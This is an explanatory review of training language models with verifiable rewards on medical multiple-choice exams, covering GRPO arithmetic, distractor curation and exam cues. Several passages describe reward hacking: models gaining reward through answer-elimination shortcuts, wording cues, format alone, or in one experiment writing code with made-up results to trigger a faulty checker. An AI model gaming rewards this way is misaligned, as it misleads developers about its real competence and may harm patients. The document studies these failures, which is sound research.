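# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on multiple-choice medical questions: shortcut answers and format-driven gains

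## What is rewarded when a model is trained on medical multiple-choice questions?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring each text it produces with a fixed rule, then adjusting the model so that texts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers first used it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. They have since applied it to medicine, often using multiple-choice exam questions. For these questions, the rule checks whether the model chose the letter that the dataset marks as correct.

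The letter of the correct option is the only medical information in the reward. A model gets the same reward whether it chooses that letter by reasoning from the patient's symptoms, ruling out implausible options, using a hint in the wording, or guessing. Many RLVR set-ups also reward the format of the answer, which is unrelated to medicine. So when a paper reports that RLVR raised a model's score on medical exams, it takes more analysis to find out what the model learned.

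### One round of training

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on building practice tasks for reasoning models, describes the basic training loop. The training program picks a question, and the model writes several answers to it. The answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of weighted candidates. A checking program, the verifier, gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. The training program then changes the model's parameters to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with another question.

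Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained their medical model AlphaMed for 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight generated answers per question. That comes to 19,200 questions, or about one pass through their final training set of 19,178.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) never shows the model a worked solution. This is its main attraction over supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts that somebody has to write or generate with a stronger commercial model. In RLVR, the model writes all of its reasoning itself. This reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text it produces before its final answer.

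### Why exam questions?

Many medical questions have no answer that a program can easily check. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a free-text reply may be partly right, incomplete, or wrong in a way that matters clinically. Such replies have to be judged, and developers may use a second language model to do it. For *CURE-Med* (2026), a multilingual medical model, GPT-4.1 gave partial credit to open-ended answers, while closed questions needed only an exact match.

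Medical exam questions suit this kind of training because experts have already written them and marked the answers, there are a great many of them, and grading only requires comparing two letters. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to apply the method to medicine, uses them for this reason. It also notes that mathematics and code have a much larger, open space of possible answers. A model will almost never find the value of an integral by chance, but if it guesses among four options it will be right a quarter of the time with no knowledge of medicine, and the prompt already contains the right answer.

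Zhang and colleagues give an example from MedQA, a dataset of licensing exam questions. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning pain on urination for a day. Her temperature and other vital signs are normal, and she has no tenderness over the kidneys. The task is to choose the best treatment.

- A. Ampicillin
- B. Ceftriaxone
- C. Ciprofloxacin
- D. Doxycycline
- E. Nitrofurantoin
- F. None of the above

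The key, the option the dataset marks as correct, is E. The other five are distractors. The examiners presumably wanted test-takers to reason, roughly, that the symptoms suggest a urinary infection, that the lack of fever and kidney tenderness suggests it has not spread beyond the bladder, and that nitrofurantoin treats a bladder infection and is acceptable at this stage of pregnancy.

Distractors vary in strength. Ceftriaxone is a fairly strong one, because somebody who mistook this for a kidney infection would have a good reason to choose it. Doxycycline is weaker. Doctors generally avoid it in pregnancy, as they do ciprofloxacin, so a candidate who has memorised that one fact and understands nothing about urinary infections can strike out two options and guess among the remaining four. The chance of a reward goes up from 17% to 25%. This is a shortcut: a way of reaching the key that does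 not use the medical reasoning the examiners wanted to test. (It is a mild one, since drug safety in pregnancy is part of what this question is about. Other shortcuts involve no medicine whatsoever.)

### The datasets

Three datasets supply most of the training questions in the experiments that follow.

| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Size | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | US medical licensing exam, real and mock | 12,723 (10,178 for training) | 4 in the common version, more in the original |
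| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | 193,155 (182,822 for training) | 4 |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical research articles | 211,268 in the training part | 3 (yes, no, maybe) |

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues collected MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American questions average about 117 tokens, and many describe a patient in detail before asking the question. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, which left four. Zhang and colleagues trained on the original version, which has more than four options and is harder, while Liu and colleagues took their training questions from a four-option copy. Both papers call the dataset MedQA, but their accuracies are not directly comparable, because random guessing scores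 25% on the four-option version and at most 20% on the other.

A model can gain very little by learning which letter is most often correct, at least in MedQA. According to the journal version of *What Disease Does This Patient Have?*, the correct answer in the American development set is A in 22.5% of questions, B in 27.1%, C in 26.1% and D in 24.3%. A model that always answered B would score about two percentage points above chance.

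MedMCQA is much larger and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) built the training set entirely from mock tests and online test series, and kept the real exam questions for development and testing. They also removed development and test questions that closely resembled others in the dataset, because near-copies of training questions would have inflated the scores.

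Each PubMedQA question comes with the abstract of a research article, minus its conclusion, and the model has to answer yes, no or maybe (*Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks*, 2024). Liu and colleagues report that a program, rather than an examiner, converted the abstracts into training questions and assigned the answers from negation cues. A model trained on these questions is therefore rewarded for agreeing with a heuristic, which it may be able to do without understanding the study. Liu and colleagues left PubMedQA out of their final training set.

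Researchers use MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA to test whether a gain carries over to questions from other sources. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and its health section has 818 questions in the version that Zhang and colleagues used. MedXpertQA contains board-style questions from a wide range of specialties, which its makers put through expert review to keep them difficult. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open model that Liu and colleagues started from, scored 58.7% on MedQA before they trained it, but only 13.0% on MedXpertQA.

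### Two common reward rules

Liu and colleagues give an output a reward of 1 if it ends with the correct letter in a box, and 0 otherwise. The box is a typesetting command for framing a final result, and it makes the letter easy for a program to find. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports a trial run on MedMCQA that also gave a point for choosing the correct option.

The reward depends on format as well as correctness. An output that argues carefully for nitrofurantoin, the correct answer, but omits the required box gets 0, the same as an output that recommends doxycycline.

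Zhang and colleagues made the layout explicit. Their program first checks whether the output has its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. An output without this layout gets −1. An output with the layout gets 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the right one. The two rules treat the same four outputs as follows:

| Output | Boxed-letter rule | Three-level rule |
|---|---|---|
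| Right answer, required layout | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, required layout | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, faulty layout | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, faulty layout | 0 | −1 |

Under the three-level rule, then, a correct answer in a faulty layout scores worse than a tidy wrong one.

The format reward is the part of a reward that depends on layout. It came from outside medicine. Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the Chinese company DeepSeek combined it with an accuracy reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that both medical projects used as a template. *InfiMed2* (2026), a medical model for text and images, gives format one-ninth the weight of accuracy, and *CURE-Med* runs a parser over each output to check for tags and numbered steps. Format rewards are useful because a grading program has to find an answer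 before it can mark it.

### From the reward to the update

The algorithm needs a baseline to determine how strongly to adjust the model, because a reward of 1 provides little new information on a question the model nearly always gets right. The difference between an output's score and this baseline is the output's advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a larger change.

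Liu and colleagues compute the advantage with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a technique that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the question about the pregnant woman, and two of them choose E. Under the boxed-letter rule, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are correct. If only one had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are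 wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing.

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If one of the two correct outputs interprets the symptoms properly and the other invents a drug allergy before choosing E, every token in both gets +1.73, including the invented allergy. An output that gets the diagnosis right but makes a mistake at the last step gets −0.58 for every token. The calculation doesn't score the reasoning separately from the final letter. A variant of GRPO scores individual reasoning steps, but it requires a way to grade each step, and an answer key contains only the correct letter.

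Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a second trained network instead of a group average. Their reward, too, depends only on the response's layout and the answer letter.

On a four-option question, eight blind guesses include two correct answers on average, and the probability of at least one is 90%. With ten options, that probability is 57%. A model that knows nothing about a question will therefore usually produce a correct answer for the algorithm to reinforce, which rarely happens on a hard mathematics problem. Luck alone should not teach the model much, because the kind of text that precedes a lucky guess on one question will precede an unlucky guess on another, and the updates roughly cancel over thousands of questions. Training still reinforces any method that beats chance, including both sound diagnosis and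 eliminating two weak distractors.

By the same arithmetic, a format reward with a small weight can affect the update as strongly as a reward for correct answers. Suppose that, under the one-to-nine weighting of *InfiMed2*, all eight answers are wrong but two have the required layout. Those two receive a reward of 0.1 and the other six receive 0. The GRPO formula converts these rewards to +1.73 and −0.58, the same values as in the example with correct answers above, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. When no answer in the group is correct, only layout varies in the reward, so layout alone determines which answers are reinforced. Once all eight answers have the right layout, the format reward adds the same amount to each and no longer affects the update.

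### What a rising reward can mean

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward. A rising curve may mean that the model is getting better at medicine. For example, it may now recognise a bladder infection more reliably and choose nitrofurantoin for that reason. If so, it should also do better on the same case without answer options.

The training curve would look much the same if the model had become better at shortcuts, either by eliminating weak distractors more consistently or by favouring wording that tends to mark the correct answer. That gain would disappear if the answer options were removed.

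Alternatively, the model may have learned only the layout. If every output has a faulty layout at the start of training, and a correct layout but a wrong answer at the end, the average reward under the three-level rule rises from −1 to 0. This is half of the reward's full range, gained without the model answering any question correctly.

Sound reasoning, shortcuts and good formatting can all raise the reward in a single training run, and even for a single output. Some of this is reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward while defeating the designer's purpose. Reward hacking includes more than shortcuts to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, saw their model begin to state its answer at the start of the section reserved for reasoning. They nevertheless concluded that medical reasoning had emerged from the training, and Liu and colleagues make a similar claim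 for AlphaMed. Those claims need evidence other than the reward, since the reward would have risen whether or not reasoning had emerged.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about clinical practice. Whether a prescription is right may depend on whether somebody first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. The author of an exam question has usually already checked these and included the relevant findings in the text, and training rewards the model for choosing the right letter whether or not it used them.

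## How can wrong reasoning earn the reward, and do harder wrong options prevent it?

A model that invents a drug allergy for the pregnant patient and then chooses nitrofurantoin gets the full reward. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this a spurious reward, because the model picks the correct answer despite flawed reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model trained with GRPO, lists this problem as a significant limitation.

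One possible remedy is to write a wrong option for every tempting mistake, so that flawed reasoning would tend to lead to one of those options and earn no reward. Guo and colleagues built a method on this idea and tested it on medical exam questions.

### How often flawed reasoning reaches the key

Guo and colleagues sort everything a model might write about a question into correct reasoning and flawed reasoning. The probability of a spurious reward is then a product:

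P(spurious reward) = P(key chosen, given flawed reasoning) × P(flawed reasoning)

How often the reasoning is flawed depends mostly on the model. How often flawed reasoning still ends at the key depends on the options as well, and Guo and colleagues describe it as a mixture of guessing and preference:

P(key chosen, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ n

- n is the number of options, including the key.
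- λ (lambda) is the weight of random guessing, from 0 (the model never guesses) to 1 (it always does).
- s is the probability that a model with flawed reasoning prefers the key when it isn't guessing. Weak distractors push s up, because even a bad argument can dismiss them. Strong distractors pull it down.

If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, flawed reasoning earns the reward 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 42.5% of the time with four options. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers this rate to 35%, a drop of only 7.5 percentage points. Keeping four options but making the distractors strong enough to halve s to 0.3 lowers the rate from 42.5% to 27.5%, a drop of 15 points.

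These inputs are invented, and the comparison depends on λ. For a model that only guesses, s has no effect and only the number of options matters. Guo and colleagues don't estimate λ or s from data, so the formula is more useful for distinguishing causes than for predicting results. The number of options and the strength of the distractors are also hard to vary separately in practice. Adding six real distractors gives six more chances that one is tempting, which also lowers s.

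Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs contain flawed reasoning and that the other 40% reach the correct answer 90% of the time. With four weak options, 25.5% of all outputs earn a spurious reward and 36% earn a deserved one, so about two in five rewards are spurious. That share would be high but plausible. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on penalising flawed reasoning during training, reports that 20% to 40% of correct outputs from several models contained flawed reasoning before any such training.

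### Guessing and elimination

Training should affect the two parts of the formula quite differently. This prediction comes from analysis, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on medical questions, though experiments in other fields bear on its assumptions.

Suppose a model has several ways of arguing about a question, and each has a hit rate, meaning how often it ends at the key. If the group of sampled answers is large, GRPO gives each approach this advantage on average:

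average advantage = (hit rate of the approach − average hit rate) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

An approach that earns the reward more often than average becomes more common, and the others become rarer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule and compares it to natural selection.

If the model guesses its letter without regard to the reasoning it has just written, every flawed argument has the same chance of earning the reward, 1/n for a question with n options, so training cannot favour one over another. But the correct letter for a given question earns the reward every time, whatever text came before it, so the model can memorise that letter. This matters most when training repeats the same questions many times, and less in a run like that of Liu and colleagues, which went through its questions about once.

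Elimination has a hit rate of its own. Here is an invented four-option example, for a model that rarely manages a proper diagnosis:

| Approach | Share of outputs | Hit rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound diagnosis | 10% | 90% | +0.81 |
| Eliminating weak distractors | 45% | 65% | +0.31 |
| Blind guessing | 45% | 25% | −0.49 |

Eliminating implausible options gives the correct answer more often than the average of 49.5%, so training reinforces it. Because this strategy works on thousands of questions, its updates add up, while those for lucky guesses would cancel out. Training would also reinforce the use of a hint in the wording that predicts the correct answer.

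Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more cheerful conclusion. They prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If p is the current share of correct reasoning, α its hit rate, β the hit rate of flawed reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are:

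- correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

The invented example satisfies the theorem's condition, with α at 90% and β at 45%. Flawed reasoning as a whole gets −0.09, as the theorem requires, but that figure averages a large negative value for guessing and a smaller positive value for elimination. A shortcut such as elimination can therefore spread for a while without contradicting the theorem.

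Under this theoretical model, whether elimination declines should depend on the distractors. If elimination succeeds 65% of the time and sound diagnosis 90%, the average hit rate rises as sound diagnosis becomes more common, and elimination starts to decline once that average passes 65%. If the distractors are so weak that elimination also succeeds 90% of the time, the reward doesn't favour sound diagnosis over elimination. Rad and colleagues find that when several approaches are equally good, the one that was most common at the start tends to prevail. They were modelling correct solutions to a problem, but if the same holds here, a language model that begins by eliminating would continue to do so.

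### Do the assumptions hold?

The idea that random errors are fairly harmless has good support. Rad and colleagues summarise a faulty checker by the share of good answers it rewards minus the share of bad answers it rewards. In their analysis, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up, as long as this difference is positive. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. If a model answering four-option questions picks the correct option 90% of the time after sound reasoning and 25% of the time, by chance, after flawed reasoning, the difference is 0.65.

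Rad and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions with a fixed key as one of the cleaner cases, which is reasonable if only the right letter matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the designer chooses what the reward should measure. If the designer wants valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also an error.

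Checker errors appear to do more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every output earned the reward within about 50 steps, and learning stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", one model began to write code with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, that model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a checker without added errors.

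A multiple-choice shortcut is a less extreme fault than a magic word. Gupta and Joshi report a closer parallel from a logic benchmark where the model is supposed to work out a rule, but the checker tests only the labels the rule predicts. After RLVR, one model listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

A systematic error in the reward does not always grow during training. A shortcut has to earn the reward reliably before training picks it up. In the arithmetic experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed three families of models as they trained on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat in two families and gradually declined in the third, even though close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs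 with real bugs.

The theory that elimination is a passing phase is also in doubt. *FAPO* presents a simulated learning curve in which flawed reasoning declines as the model improves. In the other result, accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of correct outputs stayed at around 30%, so the number of spurious rewards increased.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. None of the numbers can safely be applied to medicine.

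### Two options or ten?

If guessing were the main trouble, more options should make for better training. Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, in all its subjects and not only health. They kept 9,417 ten-option questions, used 8,004 for training and held back 1,413 for testing. They then made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the key and drawing distractors at random. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on each version and tested every result on all five. These are the accuracies in per cent at the two extremes:

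| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Models trained on two-option questions do badly on the ten-option test, which guessing during training could explain. But guessing can't explain why models trained on ten-option questions also fall short on the two-option test, by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen2. Guo and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the number of options in training and testing matters more than the number itself.

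They also compared all the scores on a common scale, correcting for the difficulty of each test. Performance peaked when training and test questions had the same number of options, and fell as the difference grew. On average it fell faster when training had too few options than when it had too many, although Qwen2 lost more when trained on ten options and tested on two than the reverse. With 1,413 test questions, each score in the table has a margin of error of around 2.5 points either way, so small differences mean little. For example, Llama's scores on the ten-option test are practically tied after training with six, eight or ten options.

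Part of the mismatch turned out to have nothing to do with knowledge. Guo and colleagues rearranged the ten-option test so that the key was equally often A, B, C and so on to J. Models trained on two options still chose A and B too often. Those trained on ten chose nearly evenly, and the untrained models were in between. (This also spoils the tidy 1 ÷ n in the formula, since a model with a favourite letter is not guessing at random.)

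The same problem appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Two-option training raised its score on the two-option test from 81.88% to 86.13%, but its ten-option score rose only from 62.63% to 62.92%. Testing with two options alone would have hidden how little of the gain carried over to questions with eight more wrong answers.

The mismatch is fairly easy to repair. A model can write the missing distractors itself. When Guo and colleagues used this method to expand two-option questions to ten, Llama's ten-option score rose from 52.44% to 56.12% and Qwen2's from 46.66% to 50.71%. Distractors written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, gave about the same result. With the added distractors, Qwen2 matched its score from training on the original ten options, but Llama stayed 2.5 points short. Training can also mix questions with different numbers of options. Averaged over the five tests,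 this came close to the best single setting for both models.

### One strong distractor or one weak one?

To measure the quality of distractors, Guo and colleagues had a model answer each ten-option question eight times. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. If three of the eight answers are wrong and two of those are ceftriaxone, ceftriaxone has a strength of 0.67.

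They then cut each question down to the key and a single distractor, trained on the result, and tested on ten options:

| Distractors in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest, judged by the model's own errors | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| One at random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| The strongest, judged by DeepSeek-V3.1's errors | 51.13 | 46.41 |
| The strongest, judged by the model's own errors | 53.22 | 46.98 |
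| All nine | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Weak distractors clearly hurt performance. Replacing a random distractor with the weakest one lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen2's by 6.8. The evidence that strong distractors help is much thinner, because the strongest one beat a random one by only 0.8 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen2. The model's eight answers can't cover all nine distractors, so at least one distractor gets no votes, and usually most get none. The weakest distractor is therefore one the model never chose in eight attempts, which may be why the drop was so large.

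Guo and colleagues say that strong distractors make even two-option training effective. That is hard to judge because they don't give the scores of Llama and Qwen2 on this test before training. Training on all ten options was still 5.4 points better for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen2. The test also had ten options, so some of that gap will be due to the mismatch in option count.

During training with the weakest distractor, the share of questions the model got right in every sample rose quickly, and its outputs became shorter. With the strongest distractor, or with all nine distractors, that share was lower and the outputs stayed longer.

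Guo and colleagues read the short outputs as a sign that the model was skipping detailed reasoning. Another possible explanation for the poor accuracy is that the training set was effectively smaller, because questions that the model gets right in every sample produce no update. The stall that Egashira and colleagues saw happened at least partly for this reason, since nearly every output earned the reward and little signal remained. Separating the two explanations would require comparing runs with the same number of questions that the model gets right in some samples and wrong in others. Easy distractors seem to be poor training material in other settings too. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trained models to find information in long texts, irrelevant documents that were easy to filter out gave the lowest score of the strategies compared. The parallel is loose, because those distractors are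 documents and not answer options.

### Counting the spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues also checked the written reasoning, because accuracy alone can't show whether better options reduce spurious rewards. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to label whether each sampled response had a correct answer and correct reasoning, and whether its reward was therefore spurious. People then verified the labels. On MMLU-Pro, going from two options to ten lowered the spurious rate from 0.241 to 0.095, across 400 pairs of responses. On MedQA, curated distractors (described next) lowered it from 0.260 to 0.110, across 200 pairs. These rates combine the two models.

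The samples are small, but drops of about 15 points are much larger than chance would produce. A rate of 0.241 isn't possible with exactly 400 responses, so a few may be missing or the rate may be an average of two rates. Guo and colleagues don't report how often people overruled DeepSeek-V3.1, which would help readers judge how reliable the labels are.

Harder questions of any kind would lower the rate somewhat, because a model that gets fewer questions right will also get fewer right for bad reasons. The share of rewarded answers that had flawed reasoning behind them would be more informative, but calculating it requires the accuracy on the same responses. Comparing two options with ten also doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, because nine random distractors are more likely than one to include something tempting. If flawed reasoning were always followed by a blind guess and were equally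 common in both versions, the rate should have fallen by a factor of five, but it fell by a factor of about two and a half.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

The method that Guo and colleagues propose, Iterative Distractor Curation, replaces weak distractors and leaves the question and the key alone. It needs a generator, which writes new distractors, and an evaluator, which tries to answer the question. The evaluator is normally the model about to go into training. For a MedQA question with three distractors, it works like this:

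1. The evaluator answers the original question several times, giving only a letter and no reasoning. Distractors that attract at least one wrong answer go into a pool.
2. If the pool has fewer than three distractors, the generator writes the missing ones. A check removes any that mean the same as the key. The evaluator tries the new version, and each new distractor that attracts a wrong answer joins the pool.
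3. Once the pool has three, the generator writes one candidate to replace the weakest. The swap goes ahead only if the candidate turns out to be stronger.
4. After seven rounds, the program looks back at every version and keeps the one with the most working distractors. If several are tied, it takes the one that the evaluator got right least often. Original distractors fill any remaining gaps.

Suppose a four-option version of the bladder infection question had ceftriaxone, doxycycline and ciprofloxacin as its distractors, and the evaluator sometimes chose ceftriaxone but never the other two. Ceftriaxone would stay, and the generator would replace the other two. Someone who knew only that doxycycline is unsuitable in pregnancy could then no longer rule out any of the options.

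However, strength is a share of the errors and doesn't measure how many errors there were. A distractor chosen in the only wrong answer out of eight has the maximum strength of 1. The choice in step 4 partly makes up for this because it depends on how often the evaluator was right.

The worked example that Guo and colleagues give for their method concerns a man who develops a heart murmur after a heart attack. The untrained model answered the original version correctly every time. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, the final version has three "new" distractors that supposedly fool the model, but they are word for word the three original ones. Either the example contains a misprint, or the same options were counted as useless at the start and effective at the end, which can happen when effectiveness is measured from only a few samples. In explaining one of its suggestions,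 the generator also attributed the murmur in the correct answer to a leaking mitral valve, but the raised oxygen level in the patient's pulmonary artery points to a hole between the ventricles.

### Did the curated questions train better models?

Guo and colleagues trained both models on five versions of MedQA. One had the original options and one had curated distractors. The other three made the questions open-answer. The first of these removed the options, the second also dropped questions that make no sense without them ("Which of the following..."), and the third used a language model to rewrite each question. The scores are averages over MedQA, the clinical part of the SuperGPQA benchmark, the health part of MMLU-Pro, MedXpertQA and PubMedQA.

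| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten as open questions | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Curated distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The headline gains of 3.23 points for Qwen2 and 3.27 for Llama are relative to the untrained models. The distractors themselves added 1.73 and 2.45 points, respectively, over training on the original options. The gains over the best open-answer conversion are 1.73 and 0.99 points.

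The improvement varied by model and benchmark. Compared with the original options, curated distractors raised Llama's score from 62.14% to 66.14% on MedQA and from 16.29% to 19.31% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Qwen2's score barely changed on MedQA (49.25% to 49.80%) but rose from 46.21% to 49.51% on the health part of MMLU-Pro.

The exception is PubMedQA, where Llama scored 77.60% after training on curated distractors, slightly below its 78.00% before any training. Training on the rewritten questions did best, at 78.80%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to format, because they ran PubMedQA as a short-answer test, which suits a model trained on open questions. The differences are so small that they may not need an explanation. But if matching formats helps the open-answer conversions on PubMedQA, it should also help the curated questions on the other four tests, which are all multiple choice,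 so the comparison in the table is biased towards keeping the options. Even so, every open-answer version beat the original options for Llama, which bears on whether removing the options is the better remedy.

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds to check that the gains were stable. Curated distractors averaged 42.55% and 51.83%, close to the first run. The column labelled as ordinary RLVR on the original questions averages 39.33% and 48.59%, nearly the same as the untrained models (39.39% and 48.63%) and well below the first runs with the original options (40.89% and 49.45%). The same pattern appears on each dataset where the untrained and original-option scores differ noticeably. The column seems to be mislabelled. If so, the repeated runs confirm the gain over no training, but the medical comparison between original and curated distractors comes from only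 one run per model.

Curated distractors also helped in the paper's other experiments. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they outperformed the original distractors by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on which model generated them. On law questions the gain was 2.73 points over three runs, though the test set had only about 100 questions. Using larger models to generate the distractors brought no consistent benefit, and Llama scored highest, at 52.49%, with distractors it had generated itself. Guo and colleagues published the work in the Findings of ACL 2026 in July. As of October, there appears to be no independent replication or detailed critique.

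### When a wrong option is right

A distractor that fools a model every time may be very well designed, or it may be a correct answer. Guo and colleagues checked for this problem in 5,000 MedQA questions. Over 35,000 rounds of generation, they found 652 candidate distractors that meant the same as the correct answer, affecting 222 questions (4.44%). Many were medical synonyms: thiamine for vitamin B1, temporal arteritis for giant cell arteritis, anti-SSA antibodies for anti-Ro antibodies. If these candidates had stayed in, a model with perfect knowledge would have earned no reward for choosing one of them.

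The check only looks for synonyms. Its instructions are to flag a distractor if it means exactly the same as the key, and to let it through if there is any difference. But an option can differ from the key and still be a good answer. For example, doctors use both nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin for bladder infections in pregnancy. If nitrofurantoin were the key and the generator offered fosfomycin as a distractor, the check would let it through because they are different drugs. The evaluator might well choose fosfomycin, in which case the method would keep it as a strong distractor and training would penalise the model for choosing a defensible treatment.

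How often this happens is unknown, because Guo and colleagues did not have doctors review the finished questions. Counting models' errors would not show how often it happens. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on nonverbal social reasoning in young children, includes 896 questions that each have one distractor written by an expert and two by a language model. When the 17 models tested got a question wrong, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each of the generated ones about 39% of the time. The generated options were more attractive, but the paper cautions that the analysis does not show that every option is valid.

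## Which cues give the answer away, and which tests show that a model uses them?

Ruling out a weak distractor takes at least a little medical knowledge, but a candidate can answer some exam questions with even less because of how the writer worded or arranged the options. Medical educators studied this in students long before anyone trained a language model on exams. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* describes test-wiseness as the ability to recognise the answer to a multiple-choice question without using knowledge of the subject. Educators use the term "item-writing flaws" for the faults in exam questions that reward test-wiseness.

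### Cues in the wording and order of the options

Most of the examples in this table are invented. The blood glucose example follows *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers.

| Cue | Example | What gives the key away |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more detailed key | Next step for a stable patient with a suspected clot in the lung: *aspirin*; *chest drain*; *discharge*; *CT scan of the lung arteries, with an anticoagulant first if the scan will be delayed* | Only one option has careful qualifications |
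| Absolute wording in distractors | Type 2 diabetes: *never requires insulin*; *always causes thirst*; *occurs only in adults*; *can go unnoticed for years* | Statements with "never", "always" or "only" are usually false |
| Grammatical agreement | The rash is most likely due to an: *allergic reaction*; *viral infection*; *bacterial infection*; *fungal infection* | Only one option can follow "an" |
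| Overlap with the question | A man has chest pain from an inflamed pericardium. The diagnosis is: *angina*; *pericarditis*; *pleurisy*; *reflux* | The key repeats a word from the question |
| Options that cover every case | The blood test will show: *low glucose*; *high glucose*; *normal glucose*; *low calcium*; *metabolic alkalosis* | One of the three glucose options must be true, so the other two can go |
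| Uneven key positions | The key is A more often than D | Always answering A beats chance |

In the glucose example, a candidate who knows nothing about diabetes goes from a 20% chance of being right to 33%.

Question writers usually create these cues by accident. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, explain that writers add detail to the correct answer to make it indisputable. They give less attention to the distractors, so grammatical errors tend to appear there.

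### How often exam questions contain them

Rush and colleagues checked a full year of exams that 50 members of the teaching staff wrote for third-year veterinary students at Kansas State University. Two researchers rated each question and settled their disagreements by discussion. Among 1,682 multiple-choice questions, 22.9% had implausible distractors, 20.6% had the longest option as the correct answer, 15.4% contained grammatical clues and 5.9% used absolute terms.

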